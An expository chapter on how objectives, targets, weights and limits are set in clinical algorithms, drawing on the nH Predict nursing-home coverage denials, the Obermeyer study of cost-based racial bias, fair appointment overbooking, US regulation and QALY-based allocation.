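# Specifying objectives for clinical AI when cost, outcomes and patient autonomy conflict

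## What a clinical algorithm's objective is and whose interests it touches

A clinical algorithm is a procedure, now usually a computer program, that turns data about a patient into a score or prediction that people use to make decisions about the patient's care. Hospitals use these programs to identify which patients a doctor should see first. Health insurers use them to help decide whether to pay for a treatment and for how long. Designers must balance holding down cost, improving health and respecting what the patient wants. These aims often agree, but when they conflict, how the designers balanced them matters a great deal and can be hard to find out.

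In 2019 Frances Walter, who was 85 and lived alone in Wisconsin, was in a nursing home recovering from a shattered shoulder. An algorithm estimated that she would be ready to leave after 16.6 days. On the 17th day her insurer, Security Health Plan, stopped paying. Ross and Herman (2023) report in the news outlet STAT that her pain was then at the top of the scale and that she could not dress, get to the bathroom or push a walker without help. She spent her life savings and enrolled in Medicaid, the public insurance for people with little money, while she fought the decision. More than a year later, a federal judge called the decision speculative and ruled that the insurer owed her for over three weeks of treatment.

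There are at least four accounts of what this system was built to achieve. NaviHealth, the company behind the algorithm, said that its tool, nH Predict, helps families and caregivers plan for the assistance a patient will need, and that it does not determine coverage. The calculation itself compared Walter with similar people in a database of past patients and estimated her length of stay from theirs. The company's sales pitch to insurers was that it would manage their members' care for the first 60 to 90 days after hospital and share the savings with them. By 2023, under a later owner, naviHealth's staff had a target of keeping stays within 1% of the predicted days. Only the first account clearly includes Walter's recovery.

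### Five places where someone sets the objective

A system's objective is what people have in effect built and rewarded it to achieve, regardless of its stated purpose. Three narrower terms help identify it. The target, or label, is the variable a model learns to predict. A proxy is a measurable quantity used in place of the one that matters. For example, a model might use how long earlier patients stayed in a nursing home as a proxy for how long this patient needs to stay. That proxy is unreliable because earlier stays also depended on what insurers would pay for and how long nursing homes preferred to keep people. A cutoff is the score at which a prediction triggers an action, such as an alert, a review or a denial.

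A weight is a number that sets how much one goal counts against another in a combined score. A designer who lets one avoided hospital readmission offset ten extra days in a nursing home has set a weight, even if no document records it. A firm limit, or constraint, is a condition the system must meet however much breaking it would improve the score. *Regulation of AI in Prior Authorization and Claims Review* (2026), from the health policy research group KFF, gives an example from US regulation, which bars private Medicare plans from deciding whether care is necessary with an algorithm that ignores the patient's individual circumstances.

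Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Alignment for Reliable Industrial AI*, call the step from human aims to a formula "goal encoding". They say it goes wrong when the formula leaves out a trade-off, uses a surrogate that misses the real goal, or ignores the conditions in which people will use the system. Surrogates such as cholesterol readings are tempting because they come in sooner and in far larger numbers than patient outcomes, which also makes it easier to train a model on them. Khan, Sauve and colleagues (2026), in *The Patient/Industry Trade-off in Medical Artificial Intelligence*, report that only 18% of randomized trials in diabetes used a main outcome that matters directly to patients, such as amputation, lost vision or pain.

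In practice an objective can enter a system at five points:

1. The target. Whoever picks the variable decides what the model will be good at predicting and, by omission, what it will miss.
2. The combination of goals. If a score has to serve more than one goal, a weight, a budget or a firm limit determines which goal gives way.
3. The cutoff. Move it, and the same model sends more patients to a specialist, or ends payment for more of them.
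4. The payment contract. A vendor that keeps part of what it saves will look for savings.
5. The rules for staff who act on the score. A prediction that a nurse may freely overrule is a different thing from one against which her manager measures her.

The official purpose may differ from all of these. Several former naviHealth employees told Ross and Herman that the algorithm was useful for understanding patients, but that the problem was how the company applied it. If they are right, someone who inspected only the model would have found a reasonable forecasting tool and missed the objective the company was using it to pursue.

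### Review, triage and how the payer pays

Walter's insurer was practicing utilization management, which means reviewing whether care is necessary and whether the plan should pay for it. The review can happen before care, when a doctor has to ask the payer for approval (prior authorization). It can also happen during care, as it did for Walter, or afterwards, when the bill arrives. The usual test is medical necessity, the standard that care must meet under the coverage rules before the payer has to pay. *Toward Responsible AI in Health Insurance Decision-Making* (Mello, Trotsyuk and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 survey of large US insurers in which 37% said they used AI for prior authorization and 56% for utilization management broadly. Government-run Medicare, the insurance mainly for people over 65, has done little review of this kind, but is now testing AI-assisted prior authorization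 in six states through a pilot called WISeR.

Triage means sorting patients by urgency so that clinicians see the most pressing cases first, and it need not involve payment. Khan and colleagues explain that the US Food and Drug Administration uses the term "computer-aided triage" for software that analyzes a radiology image and indicates whether a professional should look further. If the software makes a mistake, a patient can miss necessary care even though no one refused it.

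How hard each party tries to influence an algorithm's objective depends a good deal on how it earns money. Under fee-for-service payment, the payer pays separately for each service, so providers earn more by delivering more care. *Improving payment incentives in Medicare* (2026), from MedPAC, the commission that advises Congress on Medicare, explains why this incentive is strong. Prices roughly follow the average cost of a service, including fixed expenses, but the provider's profit on one more service is the price minus the marginal cost, which is the cost of supplying just that one. Suppose a scan costs $300 on average, including a share of the price of the machine, but each additional scan costs only $60 in staff time and supplies. At a price of $300, each additional scan earns $240, whether or not the patient needed it. One advantage of fee-for-service is that providers have less reason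 to avoid very sick patients, who may need many services.

Medicare Advantage reverses the incentive. Its private plans receive a set monthly amount per member for providing Medicare benefits, and they must pay for whatever care the member uses. MedPAC (2026) counted about 34.9 million members in 2025, or 55% of those eligible. Such a plan, which Walter had, gains by cutting useless care and also by cutting useful care, at least until quality ratings, regulators or departing members cost it money. Because the monthly amount rises with the illnesses on a member's record, plans also have a reason to record as many as they can.

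Both payment methods often apply in the same facility, since many Medicare Advantage plans pay their providers by the service. In post-acute care (rehabilitation or nursing care after a hospital stay), the nursing home may then gain from an 18th day that the insurer would prefer not to pay for. Payment alone gives neither of them a reason to choose the right length of stay.

### Who gains and who loses

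Tighter control of cover touches at least seven parties, and most of them have something on both sides.

| Party | Can gain | Can lose |
|---|---|---|
| Patient | An earlier return home; fewer needless procedures | Care still needed; savings; months spent on appeals |
| Other patients sharing the budget | Money for their own care, lower premiums, extra benefits | Cover of their own when they fall seriously ill |
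| Clinician | Faster answers on routine requests | Authority over the care plan; hours of paperwork |
| Hospital | A share of savings, under some contracts | Beds, while patients wait for approval to move on |
| Insurer | Whatever part of the set payment it does not spend | Members, quality ratings, penalties |
| Vendor | Fees or a share of savings | The contract; its reputation |
| Taxpayer | Lower public spending, if payments to plans fall too | The difference, if they do not |

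MedPAC estimates that Medicare Advantage plans spend 15% to 18% less on medical services than traditional Medicare would have spent on the same people. Yet taxpayers don't save money, because Medicare is paying 14% more for those people in 2026, a projected extra $76 billion. The main causes are that the plans attract members who cost less than their records predict and record more diagnoses. Some of the money returns to members through rebates, averaging $2,660 per person a year, which go toward lower charges and benefits such as dental care. An objective of "controlling cost" therefore needs to specify whose cost.

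### The case for counting cost

Cost still belongs in the objective despite Walter's story, because unneeded care can harm patients and has been common in post-acute care. Ross and Herman write that for decades nursing homes profited from keeping patients as long as possible, and that some billed Medicare for care that was unnecessary or never delivered. Tom Scully, who founded naviHealth after running Medicare under George W. Bush, recalled many patients spending 20 days in a nursing home because the rules allowed it. Scully had a commercial interest in this view, but a former care coordinator who had none also supported the algorithm's aim, saying that patients generally want to be at home and are less likely to get an infection there.

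The best evidence that shorter stays can be safe comes from Roy, Hutchins and colleagues (2025), in *Postacute Care Use and Outcomes Among Medicare Advantage vs Traditional Medicare Beneficiaries*. They used data on 7.3 million people hospitalized in 2015 or 2021, between which Medicare Advantage grew quickly. They identified Medicare Advantage members in 2021 who resembled people still in traditional Medicare in 2015, then compared the change in that group with the change among similar people who had stayed in traditional Medicare. Nursing-home stays fell by 6.3 days more in the Medicare Advantage group. Readmissions within 100 days were 1.5 percentage points lower, deaths were 0.3 points lower, and the share of nursing-home patients who improved in daily activities such as dressing was 2.7 points higher.

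A weakness of the study is that it included only patients who kept the same type of cover for 100 days after leaving hospital. Roy and colleagues note that members often leave Medicare Advantage after a health crisis, so the study may have missed some of the people whom short stays served worst. *Postacute Care for Medicare Advantage Enrollees Who Switched to Traditional Medicare* examines retired Ohio state employees whose mandatory Medicare Advantage plan ended. Those who moved to traditional Medicare received more intensive post-acute care, with no change in deaths or readmissions within 30 days.

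Results on function are less reassuring. Achola, Stevenson and Keohane (2023), in *Postacute Care Services Use and Outcomes*, used a national survey in which 63.1% of Medicare Advantage patients said their functioning had improved during post-acute care, compared with 71.7% in traditional Medicare. More of the Medicare Advantage group described their health as poor to begin with, which could account for part of the gap. Prusynski, D’Alonzo and colleagues (2024), in *Differences in Home Health Services and Outcomes*, compared similar patients receiving care at home and found that those in Medicare Advantage had fewer visits and were less likely to improve in self-care and mobility. Less care has therefore looked safe in terms of deaths and readmissions, but the studies disagree on whether people can wash and walk, which is what Walter's dispute was about. None of these studies isolates the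 effect of an algorithm.

The other argument for counting cost is that money spent on one patient is unavailable to another. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post-Acute Care* puts the average traditional Medicare payment for a nursing-facility stay in 2023 at $16,000. Medicare as a whole spent $1.1 trillion in 2024, or 3.8% of US economic output. MedPAC expects the share to pass 5% by 2032, which would affect taxes and the premiums that older people pay. If a system ignores cost, someone else has to make the trade-off, perhaps by raising a premium that a poorer patient cannot afford.

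The argument that saving money on one patient's care helps others depends on where the money goes. Under a fixed hospital budget, a bed that one patient vacates becomes available to the next. In Medicare Advantage, the money a plan saves by refusing a day of care may help fund another member's hearing aid, or it may go to overheads and profit, which together made up 14% of plans' projected expenses in 2024. An insurer that defends a denial by pointing to other patients should be able to show that those patients benefit.

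### What autonomy adds

An objective made up only of cost and health still leaves out the patient's choice. A patient who understands what a treatment offers may refuse it even when her doctors think it would help, which ethicists call informed refusal. A hospital's model might score her refusal as a gap in care and an insurer's model as a saving, but neither score would reflect that she had made a decision.

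Many other decisions are preference-sensitive, meaning that more than one option is reasonable and the best one depends on what the patient values. Khan and colleagues give the example of someone who cares more about quality of life and being able to do ordinary tasks than about other risks to health. They observe that physicians lean toward clinical benefit. When to leave a nursing home is often a preference-sensitive decision. One patient may accept a slower recovery in order to go home before the 17th day, while another who lives alone and is afraid of falling may want to stay longer. A forecast based on similar patients' stays can give both the same date.

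Autonomy also requires a way to contest a decision. KFF Health News' *Feds Rein In Use of Predictive Software That Limits Care* describes Judith Sullivan, 76, who could walk only a few feet after major surgery when her plan stopped paying for her nursing home. Neither the denial notice nor the nH Predict report mentioned her wound care or the stairs to her front door. She stayed another 18 days, which cost $10,406, and lost two appeals and then a hearing before a judge.

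Most people never appeal a denial. HHS OIG's *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026), from the health department's inspector general, examined requests for admission to skilled nursing facilities at 19 insurers in June 2024. The insurers denied 12% of requests. Patients or their providers appealed 18% of the denials, so more than four in five stood unchallenged. The insurers reversed 95% of the denials that were appealed. That is not the error rate for all denials, since people presumably appeal their stronger cases, and KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) points out that a reversal may only mean that the first request lacked documents.

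In an appeal, patients can challenge only what they know about. Christine Huberty, a lawyer who represents Medicare patients in Wisconsin, told Ross and Herman that she often finds the algorithm's report only after filing a legal complaint, though naviHealth says it routinely shares the findings. Patients face the same difficulty with the objective behind the report. Williams, Zannone and Mateen (2026) argue in *Alignment Plausibility* that clinicians, regulators and users cannot challenge a value nobody has put into words. Even a patient who can tell a judge that she is unable to climb her stairs can hardly dispute a staff target or a savings clause that no one has shown her.

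## Choosing what the model predicts

Choosing what a model should predict looks like a technical decision, unlike setting a staff target or a savings clause, which looks like a business one. The choice can fall to a developer who needs a number that exists for every patient. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, call it perhaps the most important decision in building a predictive tool. They had unusual access to a commercial product that hospitals were already using, including its inputs, its scores and what later happened to the patients.

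### How an interest becomes a score

The product helped health systems choose patients for care-management programs, which give patients with complex needs extra attention from nurses and extra primary care appointments. The programs are expensive, so a health system wants to offer places to the people who will benefit most. Some contracts also make the health system pay part of the cost when its patients need a lot of care.

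Someone has to turn those wishes into something a model can learn to predict from past data. The developer of this product chose total medical spending in the coming year. It trained the model to predict each patient's spending from the previous year's insurance claims, including diagnoses, procedures, drugs and costs. The health system treated the predicted cost for each new patient as a risk score and used it to rank patients. It automatically identified those above the 97th percentile for the program and asked primary care doctors to consider those above the 55th.

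This process does not separate spending that reflects illness from spending that reflects access to care. Suppose two people have equally severe diabetes. One sees a specialist regularly and has an operation, and this care costs $12,000 a year. The other cannot take time off work and skips appointments, so their care costs $5,000. A model that predicted spending perfectly would rank the first patient well above the second, though the second may have more to gain from a nurse's help. Rajkomar, Hardt and colleagues (2018), in *Ensuring Fairness in Machine Learning to Advance Health Equity*, call this label bias, which occurs when the target does not mean the same thing for all patients.

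### The care-management study

Obermeyer and colleagues studied 6,079 Black and 43,539 white insured primary care patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. At the 97th percentile of the score, where selection was automatic, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic illnesses, 26.3% more than the average of 3.8 among white patients. Black patients also had higher blood pressure, worse kidney function and more severe anemia than white patients with the same score. Their diabetes was also worse, by an amount the researchers estimate would correspond to a 30% difference in death rates.

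To see how this affected places in the program, the researchers ran a simulation that replaced the healthiest white patients above the cutoff with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The Black share of those automatically selected rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. A better algorithm should not be expected to achieve the same increase, because the simulation ranked people by the illnesses they turned out to have, which are not known when a model makes its predictions. The models the team trained fell far short of that figure.

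The algorithm did not use race as an input, and it predicted cost well for both groups. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and white patients $4,995. In the top 5% the figures were $35,541 and $34,059. Statisticians call such a score calibrated. If R is the score and Y is the outcome, calibration across race means that

E[Y | R, Black] = E[Y | R, white]

or, in words, that Black and white patients with the same score have the same outcome on average. When Y is spending, the equation roughly holds. When Y is illness, it fails badly.

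Both results arise because Black patients cost $1,801 less per year on average than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. They had fewer operations and specialist visits, though more emergency care and dialysis. Obermeyer and colleagues point to barriers such as transport, jobs and childcare, and to mistrust and bias in dealings between patients and doctors. Black patients who cost the same as White patients are therefore sicker on average. A more accurate cost model would have reproduced this gap more faithfully, so the developer could not have found the problem by checking accuracy or fixed it by improving accuracy.

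### What a different target changes

Predicting cost was still a reasonable choice on its face, since one purpose of care management is to save money. The Society of Actuaries also evaluated ten widely used algorithms on how well they predicted cost. But total cost may not have been the right cost to predict, because these programs save money mainly by preventing emergencies and hospital stays, while spending on primary care and help at home goes up.

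Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new models on the same data, changing only the target. One predicted total cost, another avoidable cost (from emergency visits and hospital stays), and the third how many chronic conditions would flare up during the year. For each model, they looked at the patients with roughly the top 3% of scores.

| Target | Share of all spending that the top group accounts for | Share of avoidable spending | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients in the top group |
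|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

The models perform similarly on most measures, but the Black share of the top group nearly doubles from the first row to the last. The middle row shows that total cost, the original target, was a poor fit even for the financial goal that justified it. A health system that cared only about preventing expensive emergencies would do better predicting avoidable cost, and it would also select about 50% more Black patients.

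The manufacturer repeated the analysis on its own national data, covering about 3.7 million commercially insured people. It found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. It then worked with the researchers on a new target that combined predicted health with predicted cost. The rest of the model stayed the same, and race was still not an input. With the new target, the excess fell by 84%, to 7,758.

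Doctors had not made up for the original target. Among the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Picking patients at random within the same score bands would have given 18.3%, and picking those with the most predicted illness in each band would have given 26.9%.

### A length-of-stay model in Chicago

The University of Chicago's hospital came close to a similar mistake without using spending. According to The Living Library, the hospital's data scientists began in late 2017 with three years of patient records, looking for what predicted length of stay. The hospital wanted to identify patients who could go home early and assign them case managers, who would remove anything that might delay their discharge. In the University of Chicago's *How algorithms can create inequality in health care*, Marshall Chin, a physician and ethicist there, says the team started with clinical data, then found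 that adding the patient's ZIP code made the predictions more accurate.

People from poor or mostly African American neighborhoods tended to stay in the hospital longer. The model would therefore have sent case managers to patients who were on average richer, whiter and better educated, and away from those most likely to need help getting home. The data scientists noticed this and reported it to the hospital's diversity and equity committee. Together they designed a checklist for building and using later models.

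The model predicted length of stay well, but the hospital needed to know how many days of delay a case manager could prevent for each patient. Prioritizing patients with short predicted stays assumed that this was a good use of a case manager's time, but someone who is about to leave anyway may have few days of delay to prevent. Obermeyer and colleagues similarly argue that the ideal target for care management is the program's benefit to each person. This is much harder to estimate than cost or illness because nobody observes the same patient both with and without the help.

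Deleting the ZIP code would not have solved this. Rajkomar, Chin and colleagues advise against relying on removing sensitive variables, because a complex model can often infer them from other data and may perform worse for everyone without them. They suggest checking whether each group receives a proportionate share of the help and, if not, adjusting who qualifies.

### Overbooking and the patients who wait

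Changing what the model predicts does not always solve the problem. Clinics lose time when patients miss appointments, so some book two people into one slot, and newer systems use a model to decide which two. Suppose two patients each have a 60% chance of turning up, independently. If the clinic gives them the same half hour, both will arrive 36% of the time and one of them will wait 30 minutes. If each has a 90% chance, both will arrive 81% of the time. A scheduler designed to keep waits short and the doctor busy will therefore double-book the people least likely to come. It will also tend to put patients who are likely to miss appointments in the next slot, where the delay carries over.

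*Overbooked and Overlooked* (Samorani, Harris and colleagues, 2019) studied appointment scheduling at a large specialty clinic where Black patients missed more appointments. Standard scheduling methods made Black patients wait about 30% longer than others. Even those who arrived on time waited longer, because patients who resembled them in the data had missed appointments.

These systems have two parts. A model predicts who will come, and a second program arranges the schedule to minimize an objective function, which is the formula that the program tries to make as small as possible:

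schedule cost = a × patients' total waiting time + b × provider's idle time + c × provider's overtime

The letters a, b and c are weights. Samorani and colleagues left the predictions alone and changed the first term. In place of the waiting time of all patients, they used the waiting time of whichever racial group could expect to wait longest. The program can then no longer improve the schedule by loading delays onto one group. Shanklin, Samorani and colleagues (2022), in *Ethical Redress of Racial Inequities in AI*, set the results beside those of other remedies:

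| What the clinic does | Gap in waiting time between Black and other patients | Loss of schedule quality |
|---|---|---|
| Uses the standard method | About 30% | None (the baseline) |
| Stops making individual predictions | None | 14% |
| Predicts without social and economic data | 10% | 4% |
| Minimizes the wait of the individuals likely to wait longest | 8% | 4% |
| Minimizes the wait of the racial group likely to wait longest | Not statistically significant | 1% |

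The most effective change was to the formula, and it required the scheduler to know each patient's race. Weakening the predictions cost the clinic more and, unless the clinic stopped using them altogether, left more of the gap in place. Samorani told Anderson (2023), a reporter for Healthcare Brew, that the formula change caused no decrease in efficiency, which slightly understates the 1% loss.

### What regulators did

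Obermeyer and colleagues did not name the product they studied, but New York's regulators identified it as Impact Pro, developed by UnitedHealth Group's subsidiary Optum. On October 25, 2019, the state's financial services superintendent and health commissioner wrote to UnitedHealth. They told the company to show that the algorithm was not racially discriminatory or stop using it, according to Government Technology. FOX 5 NY's *NY investigating UnitedHealth over use of allegedly racially biased algorithm* quotes them as calling the results unlawful "whether intentional or not". They also objected to the use of historic spending, according to MLex's *New York officials decry Optum healthcare allocation algorithm as biased* (2019), so they had identified the prediction target as the source of the problem.

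Federal rules have mostly focused on a model's inputs rather than on what it predicts. Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act bans discrimination in health programs that receive federal money, and a 2024 rule applies the ban to algorithms. The HHS Office for Civil Rights' *Ensuring Nondiscrimination Through the Use of Artificial Intelligence and Other Emerging Technologies* (2025) gives the US health department's interpretation of what the rule requires. Since May 2025, hospitals and insurers have had to make reasonable efforts to identify and reduce the risk of discrimination from tools whose inputs measure race, sex, age, disability or similar traits. Impact Pro used age and sex as inputs, but not race. A hospital would therefore have had reason to examine age and sex, but could have done so carefully without asking what the model was predicting. The general ban would still have covered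 the outcome, provided someone discovered it. A federal court vacated parts of the rule in October 2025, but HHS (2026) confirms that the other provisions remain in force.

In July 2026 HHS announced that under a different law, Title VI of the Civil Rights Act, it would no longer hold funded organizations liable for practices that affect racial groups unequally without intent to discriminate. It will still consider such disparities as evidence of intent. HHS argued that the old provisions went beyond the statute and pushed organizations to make decisions by race to satisfy a statistic. LeadingAge, an association of nonprofit providers of care for older people, notes that the change applies only to Title VI. A test of intent is likely to miss a spending target that a developer picks for ordinary business reasons.

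The new rule also deletes a provision that let funded organizations give special consideration to race to reach groups they were serving poorly. A clinic that wanted to adopt the race-aware schedule would now need legal advice. Predicting illness instead of spending raises less legal difficulty, because the revised model never uses a patient's race.

### A procedure for choosing the target

The institution has to examine the target itself because there is so little outside pressure to do so. *Guiding principles to address the impact of algorithm bias* (2023) recommends that those who build and use health algorithms explicitly identify fairness issues and trade-offs. Rajkomar and colleagues advise reviewing a model's goal with the people it affects and investigating other labels when past inequality may have distorted the first choice. These recommendations and the comparison that Obermeyer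 and colleagues ran suggest five steps.

1. Write down the decision. "Predict risk" is too vague. "Choose 300 patients to receive a nurse's help for a year" says what the score is for, how many people can benefit and what the rest will go without.
2. Name the ideal target, even if nobody can measure it. For care management it is how much better off the patient would be with the program. For Frances Walter's nursing-home stay, it was the date on which she could live safely at home.
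3. List the candidate proxies, and for each one note what could move it other than the thing that matters. Spending, for example, moves with access and prices.
4. Train a model on each candidate with the same data and the same number of places, then compare who gets in. Look at the people whom one target selects and another leaves out, by race, income, disability and neighborhood, and check how sick they are on measures that none of the models used. This requires data on race even when the model itself does not use any.
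5. Record who benefits from the difference, who chose, and why. In the care-management study, moving from total cost to chronic conditions would give up 4.4 percentage points of the spending that the top group accounts for and gain 4.3 points of its chronic illness. A payer may have a good argument for either, but it should have to make the argument.

The fourth step takes the most work, but Obermeyer and colleagues needed no new statistical technique for it, only new labels for data the hospital already held. The record from the fifth step gives a patient or regulator something to dispute. Teams should repeat the comparison after launch, as part of an audit, because prices, coverage and patients change.

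### Recent work on targets

By 2026, using cost to stand in for need had become a well-known error. Williams and colleagues cite it as their example of proxy failure, the gap between what developers want and the signal they train on. Some health systems now predict events instead. UC Davis Health (2025) uses a model to find patients who may benefit from care management before they are hospitalized. *Developing and Applying the BE-FAIR Equity Framework* (2025) gives its target as the risk of hospitalization or an emergency visit within 12 months, which resembles the avoidable-cost model's target but leaves out prices.

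The UC Davis team checked for bias by comparing predicted with actual unplanned visits across race, gender and neighborhood. This is useful, but it tests the model against its own target, and Impact Pro would have passed the same test on spending. To find out whether the target misrepresents need, a health system has to compare it with a second measure, such as blood pressure or the ability to manage at home.

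Disparities between neighborhoods can depend on how the predicted event is defined. *Precision risk assessment for pediatric hospitalization using address-level data in Cincinnati, Ohio* (2026) estimated the risk of child hospitalization for every home address in the city, once for all hospitalizations and once with an adjustment for births. The largest disparity was in the adjusted version, where sensitivity (the share of truly high-risk addresses it identified) differed by 0.14 between the areas with the most and the fewest white residents.

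Work on missed appointments has changed less. *Bringing Precision to Pediatric Care* (2025) describes an accurate model that is still used to double-book appointments, to avoid disruption and minimize the clinic's costs. In *Predicting pediatric diagnostic imaging patient no-show and extended wait-times* (2025), a team at Toronto's Hospital for Sick Children does warn that efforts to reduce missed appointments can widen social inequality. A clinic could use the same predictions to offer reminders or transport to the families most likely to miss a scan.

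### Are measures of health any better?

A serious objection is that health records come from contact with the health system, so a patient who cannot get an appointment also cannot get a diagnosis. *Research integrity and data ethics in AI-driven integrated healthcare* (2026) warns that models trained on records of unequal access may carry the inequality forward while appearing objective. Chin gives the examples of poorer patients, whose records are often scattered across several hospitals, and women, whose coronary disease doctors tend to underdiagnose. Financial incentives also affect diagnoses, as in Medicare Advantage.

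In the care-management study, this bias probably made the reported gap too small. Black patients had fewer outpatient visits than white patients (4.31 a year against 4.94), so they had fewer chances to be diagnosed. They still had more recorded illness than white patients with the same score, and laboratory results, which depend less on a doctor's judgment, showed the same pattern. A count of chronic conditions is an imperfect target, but in this study it was clearly better than spending.

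The direction of the error is not always so clear. *Preparing for the bedside* (2024), a study of a model for postpartum depression, used two sets of records. White patients had more recorded depression in the set from an academic medical center, while non-white patients had slightly more in the set from a research network with a more even racial mix. The study cautions that comparing error rates assumes there is a correct answer to compare against, but some patients who need care may never be recorded as cases. Choosing a target using either dataset alone could therefore favor the one that best reproduces which patients had already received attention.

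The objection is strongest when the target is a doctor's decision. Rajkomar and colleagues imagine a model that decides which emergency patients with chest pain need a cardiac team. If doctors used to refer too few Black women, a model that matches past referrals will look accurate but still refer too few of them. More records of the same kind would not help. A hospital could instead examine a random sample of patients, including some who rarely come in, and see which of its candidate targets best matches the findings.

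## Combining several goals: weights, budgets and firm limits

Even with a good target for each goal, a team must decide what to do when the goals conflict. For example, one patient may be sicker while another is more likely to recover, and only one of them can have the available bed or donor organ. Designers can combine the goals in a weighted sum, maximize one goal within a budget, or set firm limits that no gain on another goal may override. Most real systems use some of each. Organ allocation is the clearest case to study because the organizations that run it publish their formulas, and surgeons and patients debate them in public.

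### Weighted sums

The simplest method gives each patient a number for each goal, multiplies it by a weight and adds up the results:

score = w₁ × urgency + w₂ × expected outcome

Consider two hypothetical candidates for one organ, with both goals on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Candidate | Urgency | Expected outcome | Score at equal weights (1 and 1) | Score with urgency counted double (2 and 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
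| A | 0.8 | 0.4 | 1.2 | 2.0 |
| B | 0.4 | 0.9 | 1.3 | 1.7 |

Candidate B scores higher when urgency and outcome have equal weight, and A scores higher when urgency counts double. They tie at 1.4 when urgency counts 1.25 times as much as outcome. Medical data can improve the four numbers that describe A and B, but it cannot be used to determine whether the weight on urgency should be above or below that ratio.

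A weight also means little without the scale it multiplies. If the team rescored urgency from 0 to 10, A would win by 8.4 to 4.9, even though the published weights would still be equal at 1 and 1.

### The Pareto frontier

Some choices don't require weights. An option is on the Pareto frontier if no available alternative does better on one goal without doing worse on another. A and B are both on it. A third candidate with 0.3 for urgency and 0.4 for outcome is not, because A is more urgent and would do just as well. The same applies to policies. If a new ranking rule would both cut deaths on the waiting list and lengthen survival after transplant, people with different values can all support it. They only have to debate those values when no such improvements remain.

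Maximizing a weighted sum cannot find every policy on the frontier. Suppose one policy scores 10 on urgency and 0 on outcome, a second scores 0 and 10, and a third scores 4 on both. The third is on the frontier because neither of the first two beats it on both goals, but for any pair of weights, one of them has a higher total. A team that wants the third policy has to specify it another way, for example by requiring at least 4 on each goal. The team could also choose between the first two at random, with equal odds, each time an organ arrives, which would average 5 on each goal.

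Okada (2026), in *Dynamic Pooling and Regional Participation in Deceased-Donor Organ Allocation*, applies this kind of mixing to regions that merge their waiting lists. Merging wastes fewer organs, since a liver with no suitable recipient nearby may find one farther away, so in principle every region can gain. But a policy that treats all patients equally and maximizes their total benefit often takes so many organs from high-donation regions that those regions would do better alone. Okada therefore requires that no region lose by joining, and searches for the best policy that meets this condition. In the model, mixtures of fixed priority rankings can describe every achievable result. This simplified model assumes that compatibility works the same way for everybody, but it shows why a policy that maximizes total benefit can drive away regions whose cooperation it needs.

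### Budgets and the price of health

The second tool leaves the goals unadded. It maximizes health and treats money as a limit:

maximize h₁x₁ + h₂x₂ + … while keeping c₁x₁ + c₂x₂ + … ≤ B

Here h is the health a program would produce, c is its cost, x is 1 if the payer funds it and 0 if not, and B is the budget.

Health economists usually measure h in quality-adjusted life years, or QALYs. They multiply years of life by a number for quality, where 1 means full health and 0 means a state as bad as being dead, so four years at a quality of 0.7 make 2.8 QALYs. The quality numbers come from surveys, in which interviewers may ask, for example, how many years of full health a person would accept in place of ten years with a given condition. QALYs therefore reflect public preferences before anyone compares them with money.

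Suppose a health service has £1 million and four hypothetical programs to consider.

| Program | Cost | QALYs gained | Cost per QALY |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccination | £200,000 | 20 | £10,000 |
| Physiotherapy | £300,000 | 20 | £15,000 |
| New drug | £500,000 | 20 | £25,000 |
| Robotic surgery | £400,000 | 10 | £40,000 |

The budget pays for the first three. To fund the surgery as well, the service would have to drop the drug, losing 20 QALYs to gain 10. The budget has therefore put a price of somewhere between £25,000 and £40,000 on a QALY, though nobody chose that price. A payer can also work in the other direction. It names a price, k, and funds any program for which

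QALYs gained − (cost ÷ k) > 0

The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the health service in England on what to fund, publishes a standard price range per QALY. For most new medicines, the range was £20,000 to £30,000 from the early 2000s and is now £25,000 to £35,000, after a medicines agreement with the United States that the UK government announced in December 2025. Drug companies had argued that the old range was too low to reward new treatments. Economists at the University of York had estimated in 2015 that the health service could produce one more QALY elsewhere for about £13,000. If they were right, paying £25,000 for a QALY gives up nearly two for other patients. Other economists dispute the estimate, which rests on old spending data. The patients who lose out are hard to identify and rarely have a company speaking for them.

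### Limits on QALYs in US law

Disability groups object that QALYs assign less value to extending some people's lives. A drug might give two people ten more years each. One is in full health and gains 10 QALYs. The other uses a wheelchair, and if survey respondents rate her condition at 0.6, she gains 6, though she may value her ten years just as much.

Congress has put this objection into law. The Affordable Care Act of 2010 bars Medicare from using a threshold in dollars per QALY, or a similar measure that discounts a life because of disability, to decide what it covers or pays. The Inflation Reduction Act of 2022 lets Medicare negotiate some drug prices, but not with evidence that treats extending the life of an elderly, disabled or terminally ill person as worth less. A 2024 US health department rule under the Rehabilitation Act reaches much further, barring organizations that receive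 federal health money, including hospitals, from denying or limiting care on the basis of a measure that discounts extra life because of disability. The designer of a hospital's triage score would need to account for this rule.

One alternative counts every added year of life as 1 for everybody and still credits improvements in quality of life. This removes the wheelchair user's disadvantage, but it also treats an extra year in severe pain as equal to an extra year in good health.

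US payers still have budgets under these laws, so their decisions still imply a price for a year of life. A plan could refuse one treatment at $20,000 per year of life and pay $200,000 for another without anybody noticing. People who fear that an official price would be used against them may reasonably prefer an unofficial one, but patients who lose out under the unofficial price cannot see it.

### Firm limits

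The third tool takes some things out of the trade altogether:

maximize total benefit, while keeping each protected quantity ≥ its minimum

US law forbids buying and selling organs, however many lives a purchase might save. A large weight would not set a firm limit like this. If a designer multiplies a protected interest by 1,000, a gain of 1,001 on the other side still outweighs the loss of one unit of that interest.

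Firm limits can also reduce benefits, and a team can measure this effect by loosening a limit slightly and recording how much benefit it gains. The clinic scheduler that protected the racial group with the longest expected wait lost about 1% of schedule quality, a loss most clinics could defend. It may also be impossible to meet several limits at once. Staff will then break one of them, so the designers should decide in advance which one to relax first.

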